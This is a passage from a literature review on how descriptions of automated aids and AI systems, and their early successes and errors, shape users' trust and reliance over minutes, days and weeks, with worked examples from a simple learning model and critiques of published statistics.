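Workers gave the improving software 24 points more weight than the steady software, although its average error in the practice rounds was larger (6.3% against 5.5%). This makes sense if they expected the improvement to continue, since the two versions were equally accurate in the last practice round. It also means they gave little weight to the improving software's largest errors, which came first. Early errors can affect trust differently from late ones.

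Nobody told these workers that the software could learn, so the experiment shows the effect of visible improvement, not of a description. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that consumers often avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. A description that corrects this assumption might therefore increase reliance.

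*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested a "learning" label in five studies, in which 1,167 people made decisions about money or health and could use an algorithm. They used it more when it carried the label. Once the accuracy of its advice passed a certain threshold, use also rose more with the label than without it, so good performance widened the gap between the groups. In the speed-dating experiments, the effect of a stated accuracy had mostly survived good performance but disappeared after poor performance.

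Describing a program as able to learn also changes what a reasonable person should infer from its past results. Suppose the invoice program gets 12 of its first 20 labels right and 16 of the next 20. A clerk who thinks its accuracy is fixed should combine the two and expect about 70%. If the clerk has heard that the program learns from corrections, they have a reason to give the later cases more weight and might expect 80% or more. They would then trust the program more after its early errors without being more lenient about them.

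The label becomes a problem when the program does not improve, which a short trial may not reveal. Suppose a clerk expects the error rate to have fallen from 20% to 10%, but it is still 20%. The clerk will see about four errors in the next 20 invoices. A program with a 10% error rate would make four or more about 13% of the time, so the clerk can reasonably attribute them to chance. But it would make 20 or more errors in 100 invoices only about 0.2% of the time. To separate the effect of the label from that of visible improvement, researchers would need four groups, with and without the label, and with a system that either improves or stays the same. The group that has the label but sees no improvement would show whether the label's effect on trust eventually reverses.

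Describing the use of an algorithm as normal can also soften reactions to its errors. In *using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, participants judged mistakes by algorithms more harshly than mistakes by people. This bias shrank or disappeared when they heard that algorithms conventionally made such decisions. In their recommendations about whom to use in future, it even reversed, to the disadvantage of the human who had erred. Because the description was not about the algorithm's accuracy, no track record could refute it.

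However, people do not always judge machines more harshly than humans for their errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which participants learned about earlier errors by an AI forecaster and a human one. When the errors were the same size, participants did not abandon the AI. The researchers attribute this to a fairly rational comparison of the two forecasters' competence. A person who learns only about the AI's error cannot make this comparison and may assume that a human would have done better.

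Reliance also depends on the kind of mistake. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in four experiments that people relied less on algorithms after "blatant" mistakes, ones that even a non-expert confidently recognises. People using a luggage aid described as a "novice" seemed particularly sensitive to such easy errors, so a modest description does not always make people more tolerant.

Warning people that a system makes errors may also do little to stop them from following bad advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, robots introduced themselves as fallible and then gave random advice in simulated life-or-death decisions. Participants still frequently changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, and a humanlike manner modestly increased their trust. But the pictures they judged were ambiguous, so they could not easily tell that the advice was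 worthless. The result therefore does not show that people forgive mistakes they can clearly see.

It is harder to study in a laboratory whether people punish an algorithm's errors more than a human's over longer periods. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days with advice from a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, they tended to use it less if it came from the algorithm. Whether the adviser is a human or an algorithm can therefore matter beyond a single session.

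### Emotional and competence-based trust in robots

People who work beside a robot can see its errors at once. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues had 35 people work with a mobile robot to hang a banner, and the robot made errors. Beforehand, each person heard a description that made the robot sound either highly functional or less so. This is close to an ideal test of whether high expectations make errors more damaging to trust. But with 17 or 18 people in each group, such an experiment would usually detect only differences of almost a full standard deviation or more, which is larger than most of the framing effects in experiments with classifiers and chatbots.

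With robots, a description may also affect one kind of trust for longer than another. Researchers distinguish cognitive trust, the belief that someone is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the belief that someone cares. A factual mistake might damage cognitive trust but not affective trust. A person could then forgive a warm chatbot for wrong answers but stop believing that it knows much.

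In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of trust in 40 people who each had three conversations with a robot called Navel. In each conversation, participants talked about a personal concern, drew a card and discussed its symbols with the robot. For half of the participants, Navel had a lively face, spoke warmly and remembered their names and earlier topics. For the others, it kept a neutral face and an impersonal tone. GPT-4 tailored parts of the conversation.

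Both robots offered the same information. Averaged over the three rounds, affective trust was 5.07 with the warm robot and 4.36 with the neutral one (p = 0.009), while cognitive trust was 4.63 and 4.30 (p = 0.087). The researchers detected no change in either gap over time, but with only 40 people, they could have missed considerable narrowing. The warm robot also kept behaving warmly, so participants were exposed to the manipulation again in every round, unlike people who read a description once.

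Ning and colleagues conclude that cognitive trust forms early, while affective trust grows gradually. Affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, while the change in cognitive trust was not significant (p = 0.093). The paper gives p = 0.010 for the overall change in affective trust, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.035. The researchers did not test whether the two trends differed, and comparing 0.035 with 0.093 is weak evidence that they did. They also did not measure trust before the first conversation, so they could only infer that cognitive trust forms early from its later stability.

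The three conversations took place within about 45 minutes. Longer gaps would test whether an impression lasts without the robot there to renew it. In *The persistence of first impressions*, 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart.

Navel made no deliberate errors in the card conversations, so they cannot show which kind of trust a mistake damages more. Guo used the same robot and included a mistake. Belief in the teammate's competence fell and recovered in much the same way for the robot and the person. Belief in the robot's goodwill improved over the session, which narrowed its initial disadvantage. After the apology, however, the gap in participants' willingness to rely on the two teammates widened again, with participants more reluctant to rely on the robot.

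## Experiments that vary early performance instead of the description

Users see a system's first results soon after its description, and those results may separately affect their trust. Suppose the clerk who heard "excellent" also saw ten correct labels in a row on the first morning, while the clerk who heard "poor" saw four errors in ten. If their trust still differs after a hundred invoices, the description may have had little to do with it. To isolate the effect of early results, researchers have given everyone the same description, or none, and varied when the system succeeds and fails.

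A primacy effect occurs when early information counts for more than later information, and a recency effect occurs when the latest information counts for more. The Beta-Bernoulli model weights all cases equally and so has neither effect, which makes it a useful benchmark. Its predictions depend on the design, because an experiment with different starts cannot equalise both the later results and the totals. If two groups get different starts and then the same later results, their totals differ, and an equal-weighting learner will rightly keep some of the difference between their early estimates. If both groups get the same results in a different order, an equal-weighting learner reaches the same estimate in both, but the later results differ, which matters if people give recent cases more weight.

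### Different starts, then the same reliability

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) followed up their earlier experiment on an aid for classifying ships. In the earlier experiment, the aid was right about 90% of the first 40 ships for one group of students and 60% for the other. For the next 80 ships it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody told the students about the change. The students estimated the aid's accuracy after getting feedback on each ship. Their estimates moved towards 75% but had not reached it by the end. The latest result also had a large effect on the estimates, so a single recent error lowered them.

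Students could fall short of 75% without clinging to a first impression. Over all 120 ships, the aid was right 80% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, so if students weighted every ship equally, the groups should have finished nearly 10 points apart. If they followed the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, the average slow rate in one of the ship experiments, the gap would have been about 2 points. Only a gap well above 10 points would be evidence of a primacy effect.

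A short run of bad answers can have a more lasting effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, players saw the system's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement before finding out. The system was normally right 70% of the time, with higher confidence when it was right. After the tenth question, some players got a run of wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% or more. The table shows the average bets, in cents.

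| Confidently wrong answers in the run | Bet up to question 40 | Bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

For players who had the run of five wrong answers, the gap from the undisturbed group was 1.2 cents up to question 40 and 1.5 cents after it, so it did not shrink. If players had weighted all answers equally, about three quarters of the gap should have disappeared by question 60. The run would have left these players with an average record of 47% right after 15 questions, compared with 70% for the others, but by question 60 the records would have been 64% and 70%.

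A low bet, though, shows that players doubted their own judgment of an answer, not that they thought the system inaccurate, because they could also win by betting that an answer was wrong. After question 40, players who had seen five confidently wrong answers had nearly regained their skill at judging the system's answers (90% correct, against 92% in the undisturbed group), but they still bet less. In another version of the game, only the maths answers or only the trivia answers went wrong. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.5 cents on the other, which resembles the spillover between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found.

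Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-term, but the whole game took 6.7 minutes on average. The result shows that the effect can last for 45 further questions, but the experiment did not test whether it lasts until the next day.

### The same results in a different order

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, varied the order of a simulated classifier's correct and wrong answers while keeping its overall accuracy the same. The 111 participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each shown with the classifier's name for it and a map of the image regions that supposedly drove that choice. The classifier named 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year at university, while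 the others, mostly computing students, knew little about it. Participants received no feedback, so they had to spot the errors themselves.

Experienced participants trusted the classifier more, on average over the session, when the correct names came first (p < 0.001). The researchers detected no such difference among novices, who trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy in either order. Like the laypeople who judged skin lesions, the novices had little way to tell when the system was wrong.

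The difference in average trust is weaker evidence of a primacy effect than it looks. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures, and those who saw the correct names first saw a good record for most of the session. A learner who started with an estimate of 70%, gave it a prior weight of 10 and counted every picture equally would average 74% over the eight ratings with the correct names first and 38% with the wrong names first. The final estimate would be 52% in either order.

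Measurements taken at the end are a better test, and here the experienced participants did show a primacy effect. Those who had seen the correct names first gave higher estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy, although they had just seen 21 errors in a row. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations among experienced participants and almost none among novices. The effect of order on the final trust questionnaire was less certain, at about 0.4 standard deviations across all participants (p = 0.055).

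The participants' comments suggest how the effect of early errors can last. Of the 27 experienced people who saw the errors first, 11 said they never trusted the system, 8 that their trust grew and 5 that it fell, even though the classifier was improving. One noticed the improvement but had already dismissed the system. Without feedback, people who have seen twenty errors may also take a name they are unsure about as another error, which is the biased interpretation described earlier.

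Feedback after every case should prevent that. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 online workers whether images contained more orange or more blue. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer, and the workers learned the right one after each of 300 trials. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

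The group that started with the reliable assistant reported more trust throughout, by about half a standard deviation as estimated from the test statistic. Trust stayed roughly flat in both groups while the assistant's reliability halved for one and doubled for the other. If participants had weighted all their experience equally, the gap should have closed steadily, because the assistant's cumulative reliability in the two groups was 100% and 50% after one block, 90% and 60% after three, and 75% in both at the end.

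This looks like a strong first-impression effect, but the analysis is less convincing than the design. The published test has 452 degrees of freedom, far more than a comparison of two groups totalling 80 people allows, so it apparently treats each person's ratings in different blocks as coming from different people. If each person's ratings hardly varied between blocks, the p-value for the gap would be about 0.03 instead of below 0.001. The same error also makes a change over time harder to detect, because differences between people obscure changes within each person. Trust may therefore have followed reliability somewhat more than the reported result suggests.

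The workers' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, especially in the group that started with the reliable assistant. Holland and Neyedli infer that people kept following the assistant regardless of how much they said they trusted it.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a similar experiment without feedback, in which 80 people gave their own answer before seeing the aid's recommendation. Trust did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.82) or change over time. The rate at which people switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the improving group and fell by about 3 in the declining group. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001).

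Users can switch to the aid's answer more often when the aid is more reliable even if they learn nothing about it. When the aid is always right, users disagree with it only when they are wrong, probably on images where they were unsure and ready to change their answer. When it is right half the time, they also disagree with it on many images that they judged correctly and perhaps confidently, so they would switch less often.

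Holland and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with nearly the same task but no feedback, in which trust fell in both groups even as the aid improved. Three closely related experiments thus found different patterns of trust: a decline in both groups, no difference between groups, and a steady gap between them. Because the effect of early reliability depends so much on the procedure, it can hardly serve as a fixed correction to the framing experiments.

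Evidence from longer gaps between uses is also inconclusive. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched for two suitable homes and could ask a recommendation system for help. Its advice was either right or wrong for the whole session, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions.

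Among people who had one good session out of three, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). As with the insect pictures, this average favours an early success, which counts towards every later rating. If trust simply equalled the share of good sessions so far, it would average 61% over the three ratings when the good session came first and 11% when it came last. Under the same rule, trust would average 89% for two good sessions followed by a bad one and 39% for a bad one followed by two good ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues detected no difference between those two groups, and trust after a bad start rose in both of the later sessions. Trust seems to have followed the latest session more closely than the whole record, but the trust analysis had only about 20 people per group, so it could detect only large differences.

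### Errors at the end

If the latest results affect trust most, a late error should reduce trust more than an early one. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested this with 364 people who acted as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw a classifier label 14 images. It made at most one error, always a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Other participants had judged beforehand whether each error was severe or mild.

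Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the final image. Ratings averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. The published comparisons imply a standard error of about 0.09 for that difference, so chance could easily explain it. Severity mattered much more among late errors, where trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one.

Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors harm trust the most, particularly in the military setting, where all the significant differences between individual conditions occurred. But those differences do not include the one between a severe error at the start and a severe one at the end, which is the comparison that would isolate timing. The late-error group also rated its trust immediately after the error, whereas the early-error group had seen 13 correct labels since. A few more correct labels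 might have restored trust after the late error too.

Two brief summaries of other experiments report opposite results. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors reduce trust more than later ones. A student abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports higher trustworthiness ratings after an early error than after a late one, with no detectable difference in how far people followed the advice.

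Primacy and recency can both occur in the same person. Under the two-speed learning rule, a late error can lower the rating immediately while the slow estimate still partly reflects earlier performance. To measure a lasting impression, researchers need to wait until the system has performed normally for a while.

### Crossing a description with an early record

When an experiment assigns descriptions at random and shows everyone the same cases, early performance can change how long a framing effect lasts, but it cannot create one, because both groups see the same performance. In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy kept more of its influence after good performance than after poor performance. Researchers may therefore be more likely to conclude that framing effects last if they happen to start with easy cases than if they start with hard ones.

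The order of ordinary test cases can matter in the same way. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mainly with nurses, in which trust declined over 21 cases in one series and stayed fairly stable in another. The researchers think the difference depends partly on where right and wrong recommendations fell in the sequence.

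The effects of description and early performance are even harder to separate outside the laboratory. A vendor who calls a program excellent will also choose the invoices it processes in the demonstration, and a chatbot's description can affect the first answers users get from it.

A fair test would vary both the description and early performance, so that some people given each description see the AI start well and others see it start badly. Suppose clerks are told that the invoice program is right either 95% or 60% of the time, and they give that figure a prior weight of 15 invoices. The program then gets either 18 or 10 of the first 20 invoices right, and 64 of the next 80 in both cases. The Beta-Bernoulli model gives these estimates.

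| Description and start | After 20 invoices | After 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Heard 95%, good start | 92.1 | 83.7 |
| Heard 95%, bad start | 69.3 | 76.7 |
| Heard 60%, good start | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Heard 60%, bad start | 54.3 | 72.2 |

After 100 invoices, the description still makes a difference of 4.6 points and the start makes a difference of 7 points, so a clerk with the worse description and a good start ends up slightly ahead of one with the better description and a bad start. In this model, the description makes the same difference after either start, but the speed-dating results suggest that with real users it would make a larger difference after a good start.

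The legal experiment by Kahr et al., first published as *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, has part of this design. Participants estimated the jail sentence in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that had high or low accuracy and gave either humanlike or abstract explanations. Trust and reliance were higher with the accurate model, trust in it grew over the 20 cases, and reliance did not decline. Humanlike explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate, so presentation again mattered more when performance was good. A replication gave comparable results. But the explanations and the model's level of accuracy stayed the same throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an early impression from that of continuing experience. People's trust in one case also correlated with their trust in later ones, which could reflect a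 lasting impression or simply a trusting disposition.

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* varied how socially intelligent an AI appeared, but the AI's advice was right only when the participant's first answer was wrong. More accurate participants therefore received less accurate advice, so the researchers could not set the AI's early accuracy independently of the participant's.

None of these experiments varies a description and early results independently and then gives everyone the same long record with feedback, which a researcher would need to compare how fast the two effects fade. The third speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues came closest. It independently varied the stated accuracy and the accuracy in the first 20 cases, but workers learned of that early accuracy only as a percentage and got no feedback on the later predictions.

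## Studies that follow a false description over several days or weeks

An experiment that lasts an hour cannot show whether a description still matters the next day, when users have forgotten some of what they read and saw. A few researchers have given people a false description of a system and then followed them for days or weeks. The two main studies seem to disagree. In one, which used a laboratory aid, low expectations lasted, while high ones soon became realistic. In the other, which used cruise control in a driving simulator, low expectations faded and high ones led to a steady loss of trust.

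### An aid that was right 75% of the time

Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, had people do two tasks at once with an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. Some heard that it was 90% reliable, some heard 75% and some heard 60%. One experiment ran for two days and the other for four. Before using the aid, people expected it to be as reliable as they had heard, so the 90% and 60% groups started about 30 points apart.

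After the first day, the group told 90% no longer misjudged the aid's reliability by a detectable amount. The group told 60% underestimated it throughout each experiment. Both false figures were equally far from the true figure of 75%, so in the Beta-Bernoulli model the two groups would approach 75% at the same speed if both figures had the same prior weight.

But people can arrive at the right number without discarding the description. Suppose they give the stated figure as much weight as 40 cases and then see 60 cases, 45 of them successes. The table compares users who count every case equally with users who count each error as one and a half errors.

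| Figure heard | Estimate, cases count equally | Estimate, errors count more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.0 | 75.3 |
| 75% | 75.0 | 69.8 |
| 60% | 69.0 | 64.2 |

In the right-hand column, people who heard 90% rate the aid accurately, but this may be because two errors cancel out: the false figure still raises their ratings, while general pessimism about the aid lowers them. They still rate the aid 11 points higher than people who heard 60%. If this explanation is right, the group that heard the true figure should also have ended up too pessimistic. Comparing each group with 75% can't show how much effect the false figures still had. A better test would compare the groups that heard false figures directly with the group that heard the true one.

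An accuracy figure that is too high should also be easier to reject than one that is too low, for a statistical reason. An aid that is right 90% of the time seldom errs, so each error is strong evidence against that figure. An aid that is right 60% of the time already succeeds more often than not, so each success is only weak evidence that it is better than that. If an aid is actually right 75% of the time, it takes about 32 cases on average before its record is twenty times as likely under the true figure as under 90%. Reaching the same ratio against 60% takes about 60 cases. People who treat a stated accuracy as a claim to accept or reject would therefore hold on to the low figure for longer, though they should reject both over four days of steady use.

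The hot stove effect is a less likely explanation, because the distrustful group apparently did not avoid the aid. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in how the groups used it, and use generally stayed level or increased with experience.

### Earlier experiments on expectations and use

Earlier work at the same university, Georgia Tech, gave a more detailed account of how descriptions affect use. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) reported three studies, each run in a single session.

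In the first study, 53 students read about a warehouse management system. The favourable version described a well-tested product from an established company, and the unfavourable version described an untested prototype. On average, students who read the favourable version expected the system to work properly 95% of the time, and those who read the unfavourable version expected 72%. A few minutes earlier, the same two groups had given averages of 90% and 87% for automated systems in general. The unfavourable description therefore lowered expectations by about 16 points, while the favourable one raised them by only 5.

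This may help explain why low expectations lasted longer in the later experiments. If people already assume that automation works about nine times in ten, hearing "90%" adds little to what they believe, and they may hold that assumption loosely. Hearing "60%" gives them unexpected information about this particular aid, which they could reasonably give more weight and may also remember better.

The second study used a simulated tractor with a collision warning that was right in 108 of 120 events. Participants could check the field ahead by pressing a key. In half an hour, those with high expectations checked about 2 times on average and those with low expectations about 31 times, and the difference persisted despite the warning's errors. However, the researchers lost seven people's data to simulator faults and removed two people who checked unusually often, one from each of these groups. That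 left five people in each group, too few to support any conclusion about persistence. *Don't Let Me Down*, a 2006 conference paper, describes an experiment with the same design, probably the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

The third study is the warehouse experiment that Spain cited as an example of a framing effect that faded. Sixty students and 60 adults with an average age of 71 matched package labels while an aid signalled when a truck was full. They could look inside the truck, but this interrupted the matching by hiding the labels. They handled four blocks of 40 trucks over about 80 minutes. The aid was right 90% of the time in the first three blocks and 60% in the last. Participants lost points if they sent off a half-empty truck or let one overfill, so they also learned about errors they had failed to check for.

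In the first block, students who had read the favourable description depended on the aid 58% of the time, and those who had read the unfavourable one 40.5%. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the second block, so Mayer and colleagues conclude that it had disappeared, but their figures for how often students acted on the aid's alerts conflict with that conclusion.

| Block | Trucks seen by the end | Gap between the two groups | p-value |
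|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15.75 points | 0.05 |
| 2 | 80 | 15.5 points | about 0.08 |
| 3 | 120 | 10.5 points | about 0.25 |

The last two p-values were calculated from the published statistics. The gap hardly changed between the first block and the second, but in the second it fell just short of statistical significance. Its 95% interval in that block runs from about −2 to 33 points, so the description could have lost all of its influence by then or none of it. The results for periods when the aid was silent are no clearer. Differences between the groups were weaker in the second block than in the first, then slightly stronger again in the third, without reaching significance.

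Mayer and colleagues also suggest that descriptions affect younger people more. In the first block, the gap was about 5 points among the older adults and 17.5 among the students. But the researchers analysed the two age groups separately, and the difference between those gaps is about 13 points with a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be chance.

Another group read that the aid was very reliable but could make errors, and learned what a miss and a false alarm were. This group expected about the same performance from the aid as the group given the favourable description. Yet the students who had read about errors depended on it least, at 35%. Mayer and colleagues suggest that knowing about the kinds of error made people better at noticing errors, which led them to underestimate the aid. Two groups can therefore expect the same success rate from an aid and still use it very differently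 from the start.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers concluded that false reliability figures do not appear to affect use, but a laboratory study that runs for several days would be very unlikely to detect a small lasting effect. For example, a description might leave a 10-point difference in belief after several days. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a difference of that size went with about 1.2 times the odds of using the AI. If one group used an aid 70% of the time, the other would use it about 74% of the time. The standard deviation of use among students in the same warehouse group was about 30 points, so an experiment would need nearly 900 people in each group to detect a 4-point difference reliably.

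### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors* that drivers have heard it described as a convenience rather than a safety system.

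Beggiato and Krems published a simulator study of this system in 2013, and Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the study at greater length. They chose 51 people from nearly 400 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17. One group received a correct description of the system and its limits, another received an idealised description that left out the problems drivers would meet, and the third received an overcritical description that warned of additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same system.

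The drivers' mental models (their understanding of what the system could and could not do) converged towards that of the correctly informed group, but their trust did not follow the same pattern. Trust rose steadily among drivers given the correct description. It also rose among those given the overcritical description, from a lower starting level. Among those given the idealised description, it started slightly higher and then fell continuously. Acceptance of the system changed in the same ways.

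The thesis describes the advantage of the idealised description as temporary. Trust fell in the idealised group while it rose in the others, which suggests that the idealised group ended with lower average trust than the others, rather than just losing its lead. However, a crossing of averages is weaker evidence than a tested difference at the end. With 17 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about a third of a standard deviation, so the final order could be partly due to chance.

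Throughout each drive, the drivers could also work on a visual search task on a screen. Beggiato used their rate of work on it to measure how alert they were to possible problems, because a driver who expects trouble should look at the screen less. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in risky situations from the beginning. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met a problem once, but they then kept doing so in the corresponding situations on later drives. One encounter was apparently enough to correct their behaviour, although their trust kept falling for weeks.

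False warnings, by contrast, tended to fade. Problems that never occurred tended to drop out of drivers' mental models, and by the second drive drivers were already less alert to them. This is desirable when a warning is false, but in a separate study on real roads, true warnings faded in the same way if drivers never met the situation. The thesis therefore recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time.

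The thesis proposes that trust falls when people have to put more mental effort into correcting their understanding of a system. That does not fit the overcritical group very well, since those drivers also had to correct a false picture and their trust rose. Whether the system turns out to have more or fewer problems than people had heard seems to matter more than how much effort the correction takes.

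### Why low expectations lasted in one study and faded in the other

These findings conflict less when beliefs about a system's performance are separated from trust in it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers report how reliable people thought the aid was. Beggiato and Krems measured both understanding and trust, and in their study, too, people given an overly favourable description came to understand the system about as well as the others. People can know how good a system is and still trust it less because it was worse than they had been told.

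The disappointment model described earlier, in which trust equals the estimated accuracy plus half the difference between observed and expected accuracy, can produce both results at once. Suppose that after several days the people who heard 90% correctly estimate the aid's accuracy at 75%, while those who heard 60% still put it at 69%. The first group's trust would be 75 − 7.5, or 67.5, and the second group's would be 69 + 7.5, or 76.5. A researcher who asked these people about the aid's reliability would find that the effect of the low description had lasted and that of the high one had worn off, but one who asked about their trust would find that the high description had backfired.

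This does not explain why the pessimism itself lasted in one study and faded in the other. The kind of description probably matters. A warning about cruise control names a situation, such as a sharp bend. Each bend the car takes without trouble is evidence against the warning, and a driver who has no trouble in bends will eventually stop thinking about it. No single event can contradict a stated reliability of 60%. The aid, which was actually 75% reliable, also kept making errors, and each one fit what people had been told to expect. They would have had to keep a rough count to notice that it made fewer errors than the description implied.

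The same difference could explain why the high figure did little damage. People who are told that an aid is right 90% of the time are also being told that it is wrong 10% of the time, so the first error does not surprise them. An idealised account of cruise control mentions no failures, so a single failure shows that the account is incomplete.

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives some direct evidence that surprise matters. Each of its two simulator experiments measured trust repeatedly during a single drive in a highly automated car. Trust grew while the car worked well, dropped after a malfunction and then recovered as the car drove on without further errors. In the second experiment, some drivers were told beforehand why malfunctions might occur and how the car would respond. Their trust did not drop detectably after the malfunction.

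Surprise cannot be the whole explanation for the cruise control results. Kraus et al. found that trust recovered even when the failure was unexpected, whereas Beggiato and Krems found no recovery, although their drivers' behaviour shows they were anticipating the problems by the later drives. Kraus et al. exposed drivers to one malfunction followed by trouble-free driving, while Beggiato and Krems' drivers repeated the same track with the same limits. This may be one reason for the different results, but it does not explain why trust rose among correctly informed drivers, who met those limits just as often. Only the other group had received a misleading description, so the continuing fall in their trust may partly reflect distrust of whoever gave it. Researchers could test this by telling some of the misled drivers, after the first drive, that a page of the description had been missing by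 accident. If feeling misled is the cause, their trust should recover.

The warehouse experiment does not fit neatly with explanations based on surprise. Students who read the favourable description were told that the system was expected to make no errors, but it made about four in the first block. That should have clearly violated their expectations, yet they continued to depend on the aid more than the other groups did. They were busy with another task, and errors lost them points but put them in no simulated danger. They may not have cared enough, or been attentive enough, to feel let down. Madhavan and Wiegmann's "expert" luggage aid did lose its advantage, but only when it was right 70% of the time. High expectations may work against an aid only when it makes frequent errors.

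The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues fit Barg-Walkow and Rogers' results better. In those experiments, a low stated accuracy still reduced reliance after perfect performance, while a high one lost most of its influence after poor performance. Both studies used a number as the description. The cruise control study instead described specific behaviour, and it alone found that low expectations faded.

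Later driving research has not settled the issue. *From Concept to Action* (2024) lists several studies since 2018 on how drivers' mental models change with practice, depending on how accurate the first description was. It also warns that drivers' general understanding of a system may not match the understanding they apply while driving. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, notes mixed results on whether knowing a system's limits affects trust and reliance. If knowing the limits mattered only because it prevented surprise, it should make little difference to drivers who had already encountered them, and studies that mix new and experienced drivers would disagree.

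An experiment could separate these explanations by describing one system in two ways, by its success rate and by its specific failures, with a too favourable and a too unfavourable version of each. Each day, participants would estimate how often the system works and report how much they trust it. If the kind of description is responsible, the understated success rate should still affect estimates on the last day, but the false warnings should not. If the choice of measure is responsible, the effect on trust should reverse under both kinds of favourable description while estimates converge.

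### What several days add to a single session

A longer study does not necessarily give people more experience. Beggiato and Krems' drivers made three 56 km drives over six weeks, which would take about an hour and a half in total at an average of 110 km/h. Mayer and colleagues' participants spent about as long with the warehouse aid in one sitting. The drivers probably also met fewer cases that were informative about the cruise control's limits. Participants in the luggage and radar experiments saw a couple of hundred cases with feedback in a single session. The long studies therefore test the effect of elapsed time better than single-session studies do, but they often test repeated use less well.

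Elapsed time could make a description's effect last longer or fade sooner, depending on what people forget. Suppose two groups start 30 points apart, the description carries as much weight as 15 cases, and people see 40 cases on each of four days. If they forget nothing, 2.6 points of the gap remain at the end. If the cases lose half their weight each night but the description loses none, as might happen with a number that is easy to remember, 5 points remain. If both lose half their weight each night, less than 1 point remains. The effect of the false warnings about cruise control faded as if drivers had forgotten the description, while the effect of the low reliability figure in Barg-Walkow and Rogers' experiments lasted as if participants still remembered it.

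Measuring beliefs at the end of one day and again at the start of the next would show directly how they change between sessions. Participants see no new cases overnight, so if the gap between groups given different descriptions widens by morning, this suggests that people remembered the description better than the AI's record. Without the morning measurement, a researcher who finds that a framing effect has disappeared by the second day cannot tell whether experience removed it on the first.

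Studies also differ in how often they repeat the description. In the speed-dating experiments, the stated accuracy stayed on screen. When people read a description only at the beginning, their growing and more recent experience may outweigh it. An effect that is still present after four days under those conditions is stronger evidence of persistence than an equally large effect in a session that repeats the description 40 times. Products in daily use are often closer to the repeated case, because users see a product's name and claims each time they open it.

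Long studies also lose participants, and those who leave may be the ones who found the system worse than described. Suppose 20 people who heard a favourable description have an average trust of 55 out of 100, compared with 65 in the other group. If the five least trusting, who average 25, miss the last session, the average of the remaining 15 rises to 65. The reversal disappears from the results even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many people left each group and how much those people trusted the system when last asked.

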